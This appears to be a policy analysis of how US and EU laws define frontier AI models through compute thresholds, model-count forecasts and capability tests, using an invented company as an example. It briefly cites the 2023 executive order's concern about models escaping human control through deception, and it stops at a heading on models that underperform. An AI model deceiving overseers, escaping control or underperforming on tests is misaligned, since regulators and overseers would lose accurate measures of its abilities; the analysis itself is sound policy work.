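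Compute has the advantage that a company can estimate it before training, whereas it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. A company plans a run costing tens of millions of dollars in detail, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know that a model will cross a threshold one to three weeks before its first large run begins. Post-training complicates this. Base stops at 9 × 10^25 operations, and Main crosses 10^26 only halfway through post-training, so a company that hadn't planned that work in advance would learn late that it had a frontier model.

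Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that, at 2024 rental prices, the chips for a 10^26 run cost about $70 million and those for a 10^25 run about $7 million, not counting staff or experiments. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler also argued that the threshold was hard to evade, because a company that cut its compute to stay under it would end up with a weaker model.

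They called compute a very crude proxy for risk and wanted regulators to use it only as an "initial filter" to decide which companies must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine which safety measures a company had to take. This is a good argument for using compute in a reporting law, since the developer of a wrongly included model only has to do some paperwork and testing. The argument is weaker for models that the filter misses, because nobody is required to examine them.

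### The case against

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called compute thresholds shortsighted and wrote that they would probably fail to reduce risk. At the time, she headed Cohere For AI, according to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that drew on her essay. Cohere develops AI models.

Much of her evidence came from small models that outperformed large ones. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. She credited cleaner data, better post-training and better designs, all of which let developers get more from the same compute.

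These comparisons use the number of parameters, whereas a compute threshold is based on parameters times training tokens. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a 600-million-parameter language model that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens. Another has six times as many parameters but took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because its developer used only 3.3 trillion tokens. So some of the small models that beat larger ones may have had more training for their size. That can't explain all of the improvement, and later evidence has supported Hooker's broader point that the link between compute and capability was changing quickly.

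She also objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. At the time, no deployed model had passed the American figure, so the threshold was a guess about future models. The 2023 executive order's lower threshold for biological models was an early test of such a guess. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM used about six times the threshold amount of compute but was not obviously more dangerous than earlier models. Another developer could have avoided this lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training mix.

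Critics also complained that compute does not reflect what a developer does to make a model safe. Two models can have the same compute figure even if only one has had safety training. This is a fair criticism of compute as a measure of danger, but it matters less for deciding who should report, because an agency would want reports on both models and would want to know which one had the training.

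Hooker recommended replacing the fixed figure with one that is adjusted for each year's models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the figure and add other metrics over time. They disagreed with Hooker mainly about whether compute was good enough to start with.

### Reasoning models since 2024

During this debate, OpenAI released o1, and other developers followed with their own reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the compute used in the first large training run, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much at the time.

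That advice was soon outdated. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used roughly 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. When Heim returned to the question in the 2025 European study, he and his co-authors recommended counting post-training, and wrote that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

Reasoning training also lets developers reach the same performance with much less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that this training can cut the compute for the first run roughly tenfold, although the figure varies by benchmark and the data are limited. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on the first run and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million for the first run and the same $2 million for post-training.

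Epoch AI thinks this explains why OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier the same year. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing the pattern would have taken GPT-5 to about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI was under pressure from rivals and short of time, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

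In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the compute used in the industry's largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but most of the leading models, not only OpenAI's, used less than three times as much as GPT-4. The models trained with the most compute were often not the best.

The tenfold saving can bring a model below a compute threshold. A developer that would have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP without reasoning training might now reach the same performance with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP plus some post-training. That model would still be above the European threshold but below those in the California and New York laws. The saving also weakens Heim and Koessler's point about evasion, since a company can now stay below a threshold and give up less performance than it would have in 2024.

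In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath, suggest that some developers might stop training just below the threshold and release models with errors and biases that a little more training would have reduced. It's unclear how often this would happen. Reporting is a small burden compared with falling behind a competitor, but licensing or mandatory testing would give developers more reason to stop early.

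Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary, because OpenAI had scaled up post-training so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total budget. Further gains would then require much bigger runs again, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include experiments and serving customers, so they don't show how large any particular training run was.

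### Compute spent on answering

Reasoning models also use far more compute after training, when they produce answers (inference compute). A developer can let a model think for longer, have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or have it search through possible solutions. These techniques improve results without changing the weights. Hooker cited estimates that some of them improved results as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. None of this inference compute counts towards a legal threshold, so the same model can have quite different abilities depending on how much compute its operator uses per question.

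Erben and colleagues left out inference compute because they expected companies further down the supply chain, not the model's developer, to apply these techniques. That is only partly true, since OpenAI sells its reasoning models directly and decides how long they can think. A better reason is that nobody could calculate total inference compute in advance, because it depends on how customers use the model. The total would also keep growing for as long as the model was on sale, so even a weak model would eventually cross the threshold if it was popular enough.

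Inference during training is different, because a developer can measure it and it shapes the final model. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks can use far more compute than the adjustments to its weights. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, needed about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning step would miss more than 99 percent of this compute. The Commission's general rule and the European study's would both include the attempts. California counts compute "for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes them too, though the statute doesn't address the question.

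### The European study and the choice of line

The Joint Research Centre (2025) published the study by Erben and colleagues in October, in a collection of outside research meant to help the Commission apply the AI Act. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position. Erben and colleagues defend compute as the best available measure, but with more reservations than Heim and Koessler had a year earlier. They say the correlation between capability and the compute used in the first large run has weakened, and they describe two ways the approach could fail. Developers might keep improving old models through post-training that uses little compute, which would raise capability while total compute hardly changed. Or algorithms might improve faster than training runs grow, which would force regulators to keep lowering the threshold and bring in many outdated models.

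They thought the first of these would "invalidate compute-based governance entirely" but saw no sign of it yet. GPT-5 came close enough to show that the danger is realistic, though it was not quite an example because OpenAI post-trained a smaller model and expected to return to larger ones.

The study's main recommendation was to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, so that compute would identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. According to the study, 10^25 would also catch older models that probably posed no systemic risk. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on what the Commission wants it to do. It saves regulators' time if the largest training runs produce the most capable models, but with reasoning training, a model at 3 × 10^25 may be at the frontier and would be missed.

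A second proposal would make this worse. To limit paperwork, it would let providers leave out of detailed tracking any operations that together make up less than 20 percent of total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. Post-training is 18 percent of Main's total, so on a literal reading the invented company could leave it out and report 9 × 10^25, just below the proposed line. The exemption made sense when post-training used a negligible share of compute, but it now covers the part of training where developers have made some of their largest gains.

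The EU's AI Act doesn't rely on compute alone. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be a systemic-risk model, but its provider can argue that it isn't one, and the Commission can designate a model below the line if its abilities or impact justify it. The Commission takes a similar approach to deciding what counts as a general-purpose model. The guideline is 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, but a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is still outside the rules because it can do only one thing. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, nonetheless criticises the Act's reliance on a single number as a departure from its originally neutral, context-based design.

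The American laws have no such correction. The Institute for Law & AI explains that crossing the European compute threshold is enough to put a model in the top category, but models below it can also qualify. Under the 2023 executive order's interim definition, all models above the threshold qualified, and no others did. SB 53 works the same way. If compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability, the Commission can make decisions about individual models, but California would have to change its law.

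California's legislators had tried to allow for this. A May 2024 version of SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to match the general performance of a 10^26 model from 2024. After complaints that the bill would hold back innovation, they replaced this clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would have narrowed the bill's reach as chips got cheaper. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and commissioned a report from Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as the number, though SB 53 kept compute as the metric.

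## How many models a compute threshold catches, and how it is changed

California's 10^26 threshold stays fixed until the legislature changes it, while the largest training runs keep growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run in about 17 months will use ten times as much compute as today's largest.

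The same thing has already happened to lower thresholds. Epoch AI found only two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 at that scale in 2023 alone. An agency set up in 2020 to look at every model above 10^23 would have needed a much bigger staff within three years. Two forecasts from 2025 estimate how soon this will happen at 10^25 and 10^26.

### Two forecasts and how they work

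Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the total supply of computing power and divide it up.

1. **Total compute.** They had two estimates of how fast AI computing was growing. Past training runs suggested 6.3 times a year, and an analysis of chip supply suggested 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which they call a subjective choice, and got about 4.1 times a year.
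2. **Share for training.** They assumed that 40 percent of this compute would train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and to answering users.
3. **Spread over model sizes.** In the years from 2017 to 2023, roughly 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of that year's largest, and most of the rest to models up to ten times smaller again. They assumed that this would continue. They also assumed that the largest run would take between 5 and 50 percent of each year's training compute.

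They then filled each size band with models of random sizes until the band's compute ran out, and counted the models above each threshold. In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the top band contained about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for two models as big as Gemini Ultra or 24 models a tenth its size. Because the count depends on the sizes drawn, they ran the calculation 1,000 times and gave the forecast as ranges.

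Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the number of models instead. The researchers projected the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. They assumed the number of notable models would grow by 18 percent a year, and drew each future model's size from the pattern of sizes since 2010. They found that the world couldn't power all this training, so they cut the projected cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion in their main scenario.

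The table shows the middle estimates, with 90 percent ranges for Kumar and Manning. The threshold columns give running totals, while the last column counts only the new models in each year.

| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run, Kumar and Manning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | About 10 | 14 (7–25) |
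| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | About 80 | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | No figure given | 15 (7–35) |
| 2029 | Not forecast | Not forecast | Over 200 | Not forecast |

Epoch AI projects 80 models above 10^26 FLOP about a year earlier than Kumar and Manning do, but its own scenarios differ by much more than that. They range from 10 to 80 models by the start of 2027, and from about 60 to 500 by 2030. The low scenario assumes that investment stalls and only one or two developers keep up.

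In both forecasts, each year adds more models than the one before. By the middle estimates, the European Commission would see roughly 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026 and 48, or almost one a week, in 2028.

### Why the relative count stays steady

In the last column of the table, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would catch 14 to 16 models every year, but the count is this steady almost entirely because of the assumptions. Suppose the largest run takes 16 percent of the year's training compute, the middle of the range Kumar and Manning used, and models within a factor of ten of it take 90 percent. If their sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average model is about 40 percent as big as the largest, or 6 percent of the total. Dividing 90 by 6 gives 15 models. The result is the same whether total compute doubles each year or grows tenfold, because the calculation uses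 only shares of the total.

The number of models caught depends on how crowded the frontier is. If one company pulls far ahead, very few others come within a factor of ten of its compute. The actual count was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell inside the 90 percent range. This is limited support because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Their estimate for the end of 2024 was a slightly better test. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 and the real count was 24, though they had set that year's largest model to match the data.

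The 40 percent training share also looks high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. That is 10 percent, and the share would be lower if compute for serving customers were counted. If the whole industry were like OpenAI, the training budget would be at most a quarter of the assumed amount, and the forecast would come true a year or more later. But one company's spending in one year is weak evidence about the whole industry.

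### What the actual count shows

Epoch AI keeps a list of publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP. The latest full version, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models from 12 developers, including eight from OpenAI. The researchers couldn't rule out that another 22 were above the threshold, so the true figure was between 33 and 55. That range is reasonably consistent with the forecast of 45 for the end of 2025.

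The comparison is much less useful at 10^26. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model over that threshold. Epoch AI has since published estimates above 10^26 for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, and the mid-2025 list has a speculative one for Claude Opus 4. These bring the total to four, while the projection was about 30 by the start of 2027.

Epoch AI has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all leading models of 2026, because their developers haven't disclosed enough. Some of them may well be above 10^26, so the projection wasn't necessarily wrong by a factor of seven. But the estimate for GPT-5 is only 6.6 × 10^25, and other leading models may also be below 10^26.

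The largest known training run is a further sign of how little outsiders can see. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have been more than six times that size by then. Either growth has slowed or companies have stopped disclosing their largest runs. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that he didn't expect a new 10^27 run for the first stage of training until 2027. He thought such a run would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had roughly 500,000 in total at the start of 2025.

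### Why counts disagree

Many of the compute figures are estimates based on benchmark scores. Epoch AI rates its estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models. Where a developer has published too little, it estimates how much compute a model probably used by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

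An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the score method gives 1.5 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold. The gap is larger for GPT-4.5. The mid-2025 list gives it 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold, but Epoch AI later gave it 3.8 × 10^26, well above that threshold.

The score method also overstates how much compute an efficient model took. Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models, because their scores depend heavily on how long they reason. Most leading models are now reasoning models, which explains many of the recent blanks.

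Another reason is that both forecasts use a database of "notable" models. A model is included if it has over 1,000 citations, cost more than $1 million to train, has a million monthly users, set a performance record or is clearly historically important. Nearly every model at the frontier qualifies, but smaller ones often don't. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, and only 156 of them were notable. The undercount gets worse as a threshold falls behind the frontier. By 2028, the largest training run may be a hundred or even a thousand times larger than 10^25 FLOP, so the forecast of 165 models above that threshold is probably too low, perhaps by several times.

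The total also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from V3, are a single entry. The Commission's rule is similar. However, the mid-2025 list has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which should be one entry if OpenAI built all three from the same large run. California requires a separate transparency report for a substantially modified version, so a count of those reports would be higher still.

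Public databases omit models that developers keep secret. An outsider would find the invented company's run behind Base and Main but not Internal. Counts can also be too high. Kumar and Manning point out that their totals include models sold only in China, which American and European rules don't cover. The Commission's official list of systemic-risk models would settle some of these questions for Europe, but no equivalent exists for the American threshold.

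### Whether the threshold should go up or down

The forecasts seem to support a higher threshold. Kumar and Manning say governments can either hire more people and regulate the less risky models more lightly, or narrow the law. Erben and colleagues propose the second option, raising the European threshold to 10^26. According to the table, this would cut the number of models covered at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24, but that number would reach 81 by the end of 2028, so the Commission would gain two years.

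The argument for keeping the threshold where it is, or even lowering it, is that the same amount of compute produces a better model every year. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. If the factor is three, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2028 would match one that needed 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025. An agency that raised its threshold to limit the number of models it covers would then exempt models more capable than any it was set up to monitor.

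DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released with open weights in April 2026, scores almost the same as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates V4-Pro's training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5 and just under the European threshold. Given the Commission's 30 percent margin for error, V4-Pro could be above or below that threshold.

Kumar and Manning note that whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on where the danger comes from. If a model is risky mainly because it can do things that no earlier model could, the threshold should rise with the frontier, and a model that was frightening in 2025 can fall below it once people have had time to adapt. But if the worry is that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it is no less dangerous because a better one now exists. In that case the threshold should fall as algorithms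 improve, and the number of models it covers will grow very large. Legislators have mostly talked as if they held this second view, but their worries about paperwork fit a rising threshold better.

### Who can change it

The EU has the quickest formal procedure for changing its threshold. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission can do this by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states can block but don't have to pass. Maldonado notes that the article lists more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons for a change. The article doesn't set the size or timing of changes, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that there is no formula for adjusting the threshold.

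Even if the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, providers can contest the presumption that their models belong in the Act's top category. The Act defines that category by comparison with the most advanced models, so as the frontier advances, the provider of an older 10^25 model should find it easier to show that its model no longer belongs. The Commission would still have to review each argument, which could take a lot of time with 77 models over the threshold.

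California relies on its Department of Technology to advise legislators each year. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this review as the law's answer to the risk of covering more and more developers. The first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of required reports, listed none as filed in August 2026. Even if legislators act on them in 2027, an ordinary bill would not apply until January 2028. If fivefold yearly growth continues, the largest runs would by then be five times bigger than when the department wrote its advice. New York and Illinois would also have to amend their own laws to keep the three states matching.

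The FRONTIER Act allows its dollar amounts to be raised but not lowered, which protects companies from an official who wants to regulate more of them. A similar limit on the compute threshold would be a bad idea, because officials could raise it as the number of covered models grows but could not lower it to cover a model like V4-Pro.

Maldonado wants Congress to go further and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly.

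### Thresholds that move by themselves

A law could avoid these procedures by tying the threshold to the largest training run. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator looks at the largest existing model every three months, and any model trained in the next three months that is at least a tenth as big has to meet extra requirements.

Because Grok 4 had the largest known training run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is lower than the American threshold, so it would cover GPT-5, going by its estimated training compute, and the invented company's Base as well as Main. If somebody completes a 10^27 FLOP run in 2027, the threshold would rise to 10^26 FLOP.

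Tying the threshold to the largest training run would let one company's spending decide who else has to report. Transformer describes Grok 4 as the product of an attempt to win by brute force, and not markedly better than smaller rivals, yet it would set the threshold for all of them. A company planning a run also couldn't be sure whether the run would be above the threshold, and being able to know this in advance was one of the main attractions of using compute. The figure for the largest run would normally come from the company that did it, which might be in a country that doesn't share such information, and a secret run wouldn't be counted.

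Ranking models by training compute would be simpler. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. A regulator could use the same definition, but it would need compute figures for all the leading models, and a company's model could miss the top ten because of a rival's release the week before.

A cost floor is the other self-adjusting design, because a fixed dollar amount buys more compute as chips get cheaper. New York's original law covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. According to Maldonado, the March 2026 amendments removed this requirement and the law's coverage of distilled models.

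At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has been growing by 49 percent a year. If rental prices have followed, the same money buys about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and will buy 7 × 10^26 in 2028. The floor would therefore have worked as a compute threshold that rose by about half every year. The frontier has grown far faster than that, but the rise would still have removed some models from coverage. The invented company's Main, at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, would never have been covered. Internal would cost about $160 million to train in 2026 and would be covered, but the same run would cost about $70 million in 2028 and wouldn't have to be reported.

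## Capability tests as the dividing line

A capability definition classifies models by what they can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. It would treat DeepSeek's V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 alike because their benchmark scores are almost the same. This would fix the worst fault of a compute threshold, as long as someone can measure capability well enough to settle disputes.

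Legislators can define frontier models by capability in three ways. They can set a threshold for a model's average score across many kinds of tests. They can name a dangerous task, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and cover any model that can do it. Or they can cover any model that matches the strongest existing ones.

### A general score: SB 1047 in May 2024

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 on the usual benchmarks of general performance.

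A developer could apply this clause without running any tests, because it depends on the performance expected from a given amount of compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance threefold each year, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027. Across the range of estimates that Epoch AI cites, the 2026 figure could be anywhere from 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^25. The invented company's Small took 5 × 10^24, so if it was trained in 2026, the company and the state could each cite a respectable estimate and disagree about whether the clause covers it.

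The Institute for Law & AI points out that the parity clause widened the bill, because a model had to meet only one of the two tests, while the cost floor that replaced it was an additional requirement.

A federal law with the same clause would face an extra difficulty because the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute in *Loper Bright* (2024). The Institute warns that companies could challenge any yearly compute figure an agency derived from the clause unless Congress had explicitly authorised the agency to set one. Even with that authority, the agency might be allowed to consider only compute.

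### A named danger: the 2023 executive order

President Biden's order contained two definitions. Companies reported according to the first, a set of compute figures meant to apply until the Commerce Department wrote permanent conditions. The second defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked in a wide range of contexts, and performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception.

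A model could meet this definition even if its developer had added safeguards or it showed the ability only after an easy modification. That makes sense for published weights, since anyone who downloads them can train the safeguards away. The parameter floor is harder to defend. If Small had 8 billion parameters, it would fall outside the definition however good it was at breaking into computers.

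Of the three approaches, defining frontier models by their dangerous capabilities most closely matches what legislators fear, and it gives a reason for setting the threshold at a particular level. But the order did not specify how to measure "high levels of performance" or how much easier counts as "substantially" easier. The Institute for Law & AI notes that nobody can determine either with the certainty of a FLOP count.

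### Parity with the strongest models: the EU AI Act

The EU defines systemic-risk models by their "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) of the AI Act describes as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard rises as models improve, so nobody has to update a numerical threshold.

Someone still has to decide which models are the most advanced. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a May memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, lists seven: ChatGPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark, Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. The memo includes one model per company and gives no scores, so another expert could easily produce a different list. Companies also can't compare their models with unreleased ones they have never heard of, such as the invented company's Internal, which may be stronger than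 anything on sale.

Article 3(64) also leaves open whether a model must match the leaders overall or only in one field. The argument in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) depends partly on the answer. ESM3 designs proteins and took 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the European threshold. The paper argues that the Commission could still designate it because it is among the best models at protein design and could help with some stages of making a biological weapon. But ESM3 can't match a leading chatbot at most things. The Commission would also have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, although the Commission's guidelines usually identify such models by their ability to generate language, images or video.

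Lawyers disagree about whether matching the capabilities of the most advanced models is enough to put a model in the systemic-risk category. On a plain reading, high-impact capabilities are sufficient under Article 51 of the EU AI Act. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the Act read as a whole also requires the model to pose a systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines separately. On that view, a very capable model that could do little harm would fall outside the category.

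### What each bar does to the invented company

Suppose the three strongest models in the world score between 80 and 84 on a general 100-point test. Main scores 78 and Small 62, while a typical 10^26 model from 2024 scored 50. On a separate test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Main completes 70 percent of the tasks. Small completes 35 percent by itself and 55 percent when testers give it a debugger and several attempts at each task.

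| Bar | Does Main pass it? | Does Small pass it? |
|---|---|---|
| General score of at least 70 | Yes | No |
| General score of at least 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Half of the software-flaw tasks | Yes | Only with tools and repeated attempts |
| Parity with today's strongest models (80) | No | No |
| Parity with a 10^26 model of 2024 (50) | Yes | Yes |

Hooker's complaint that no government had explained its compute figure also applies to capability scores, since it is hard to say why a general score of 70 is a better threshold than 60. The strict parity test oddly excludes Main by two points, although Main took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train and is on sale to the public. In Europe the compute presumption would still cover Main, and it would cover Small too because the Commission treats both as one model. Small's own abilities would matter more if an unrelated firm had trained it, or in an American state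 that switched from compute to capability.

### How a provider can rebut the presumption

A provider that disputes the Act's 10^25 presumption must still notify the Commission. The notification can include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

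According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can argue either that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Orrick adds that the burden of proof is on the provider, and that the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 55 when the leaders score over 80 therefore has a fair case, but the case would be much harder to make at 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

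Filing the arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties run from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that had put off its risk assessment would have been in breach all along.

### How the Commission can designate a model

The European Commission can also put a model into the category on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria: the number of parameters, the data set, training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, reach among businesses, and the number of end users. On test results, the Commission has said that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

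Six months after a designation, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider it, but only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission could use this to cover DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at just under 10^25 FLOP. In principle it might not need to, because the duty to notify applies to any model with high-impact capabilities. A provider that finds its smaller model as capable as the leading ones has two weeks to report it, but this depends on the provider testing its own model and reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

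### No confirmed official list

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models but sets no deadline, and it allows for the protection of trade secrets. One law firm reports on its website that a first list came out in May 2026, but the Commission's pages don't support this.

The Commission's Article 52 page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, links to its guidelines but not to a list. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announces the August start of enforcement, mentions a first list, but of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, has been receiving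 information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025, but it names no model. None of these pages reports a designation either, so the May list remains unconfirmed.

The AI Office appears to have its own working list of systemic-risk models. On 24 August 2026 it sent providers its first formal requests for information, and Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, also reads the requests as a sign that the Office expects companies to have checked the systemic-risk criteria themselves.

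Without a public list, outsiders are making their own. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) checked whether providers had published the required summaries of their training data. It concluded that OpenAI's Luna and Sol both carry systemic risk because they are large, advanced and leading models. That is a sensible guess, but it isn't based on any test result, and a researcher trying to audit the Commission's count has no official list to compare it with.

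### Problems with the tests

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required companies to report planned training runs. A law that relied only on capability tests could not do this, because a model must exist before it can be tested. If the law defined frontier models by parity with the best existing models, a company also could not be sure during training that its model would qualify, because a rival may release a better one first.

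Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. In the invented example, tools and repeated attempts raise Small's score from 35 to 55 percent without any change to its weights. A law could fix the tools, attempts and time allowed, but determined users will soon improve on those conditions. It is better to add a safety margin. If good tools usually add 20 points, the regulator can set the threshold at 30 percent for models tested without them. This would bring in some harmless models, which is acceptable if they only have to be reported but hard to justify if they are banned.

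Scoring rules matter as much as the effort put into testing. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes how OpenAI scored refusals in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a test could mean that it was unable to do the task or merely unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70% under OpenAI's rule, 40% if refusals count as failures, and 57% if testers leave refusals out. With a legal threshold of 50%, the law would apply to the model under the first and third rules but not the second.

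OpenAI made the cautious choice, which is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss it. But competitors don't have to choose the same way, and a company that wanted to avoid coverage wouldn't. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public catalogue of the points where developers make such judgements, so that officials can compare companies. This isn't enough for a legal definition. If two companies have identical models, the law should cover both or neither, so the regulator has to choose the scoring rule.

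Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was hard in 2020, when GPT-3 answered about 44 percent correctly. GPT-4 reached 86 percent in 2023, and the leading models soon had such similar high scores that a few errors in the answer key could change their order. A law that used a fixed MMLU score as its threshold would eventually cover models that run on a laptop. The EU allows for this by letting the Commission add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. The Joint Research Centre collection that included the compute study also has a report on identifying high-impact capabilities and another on safety benchmarks.

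### Models that underperform

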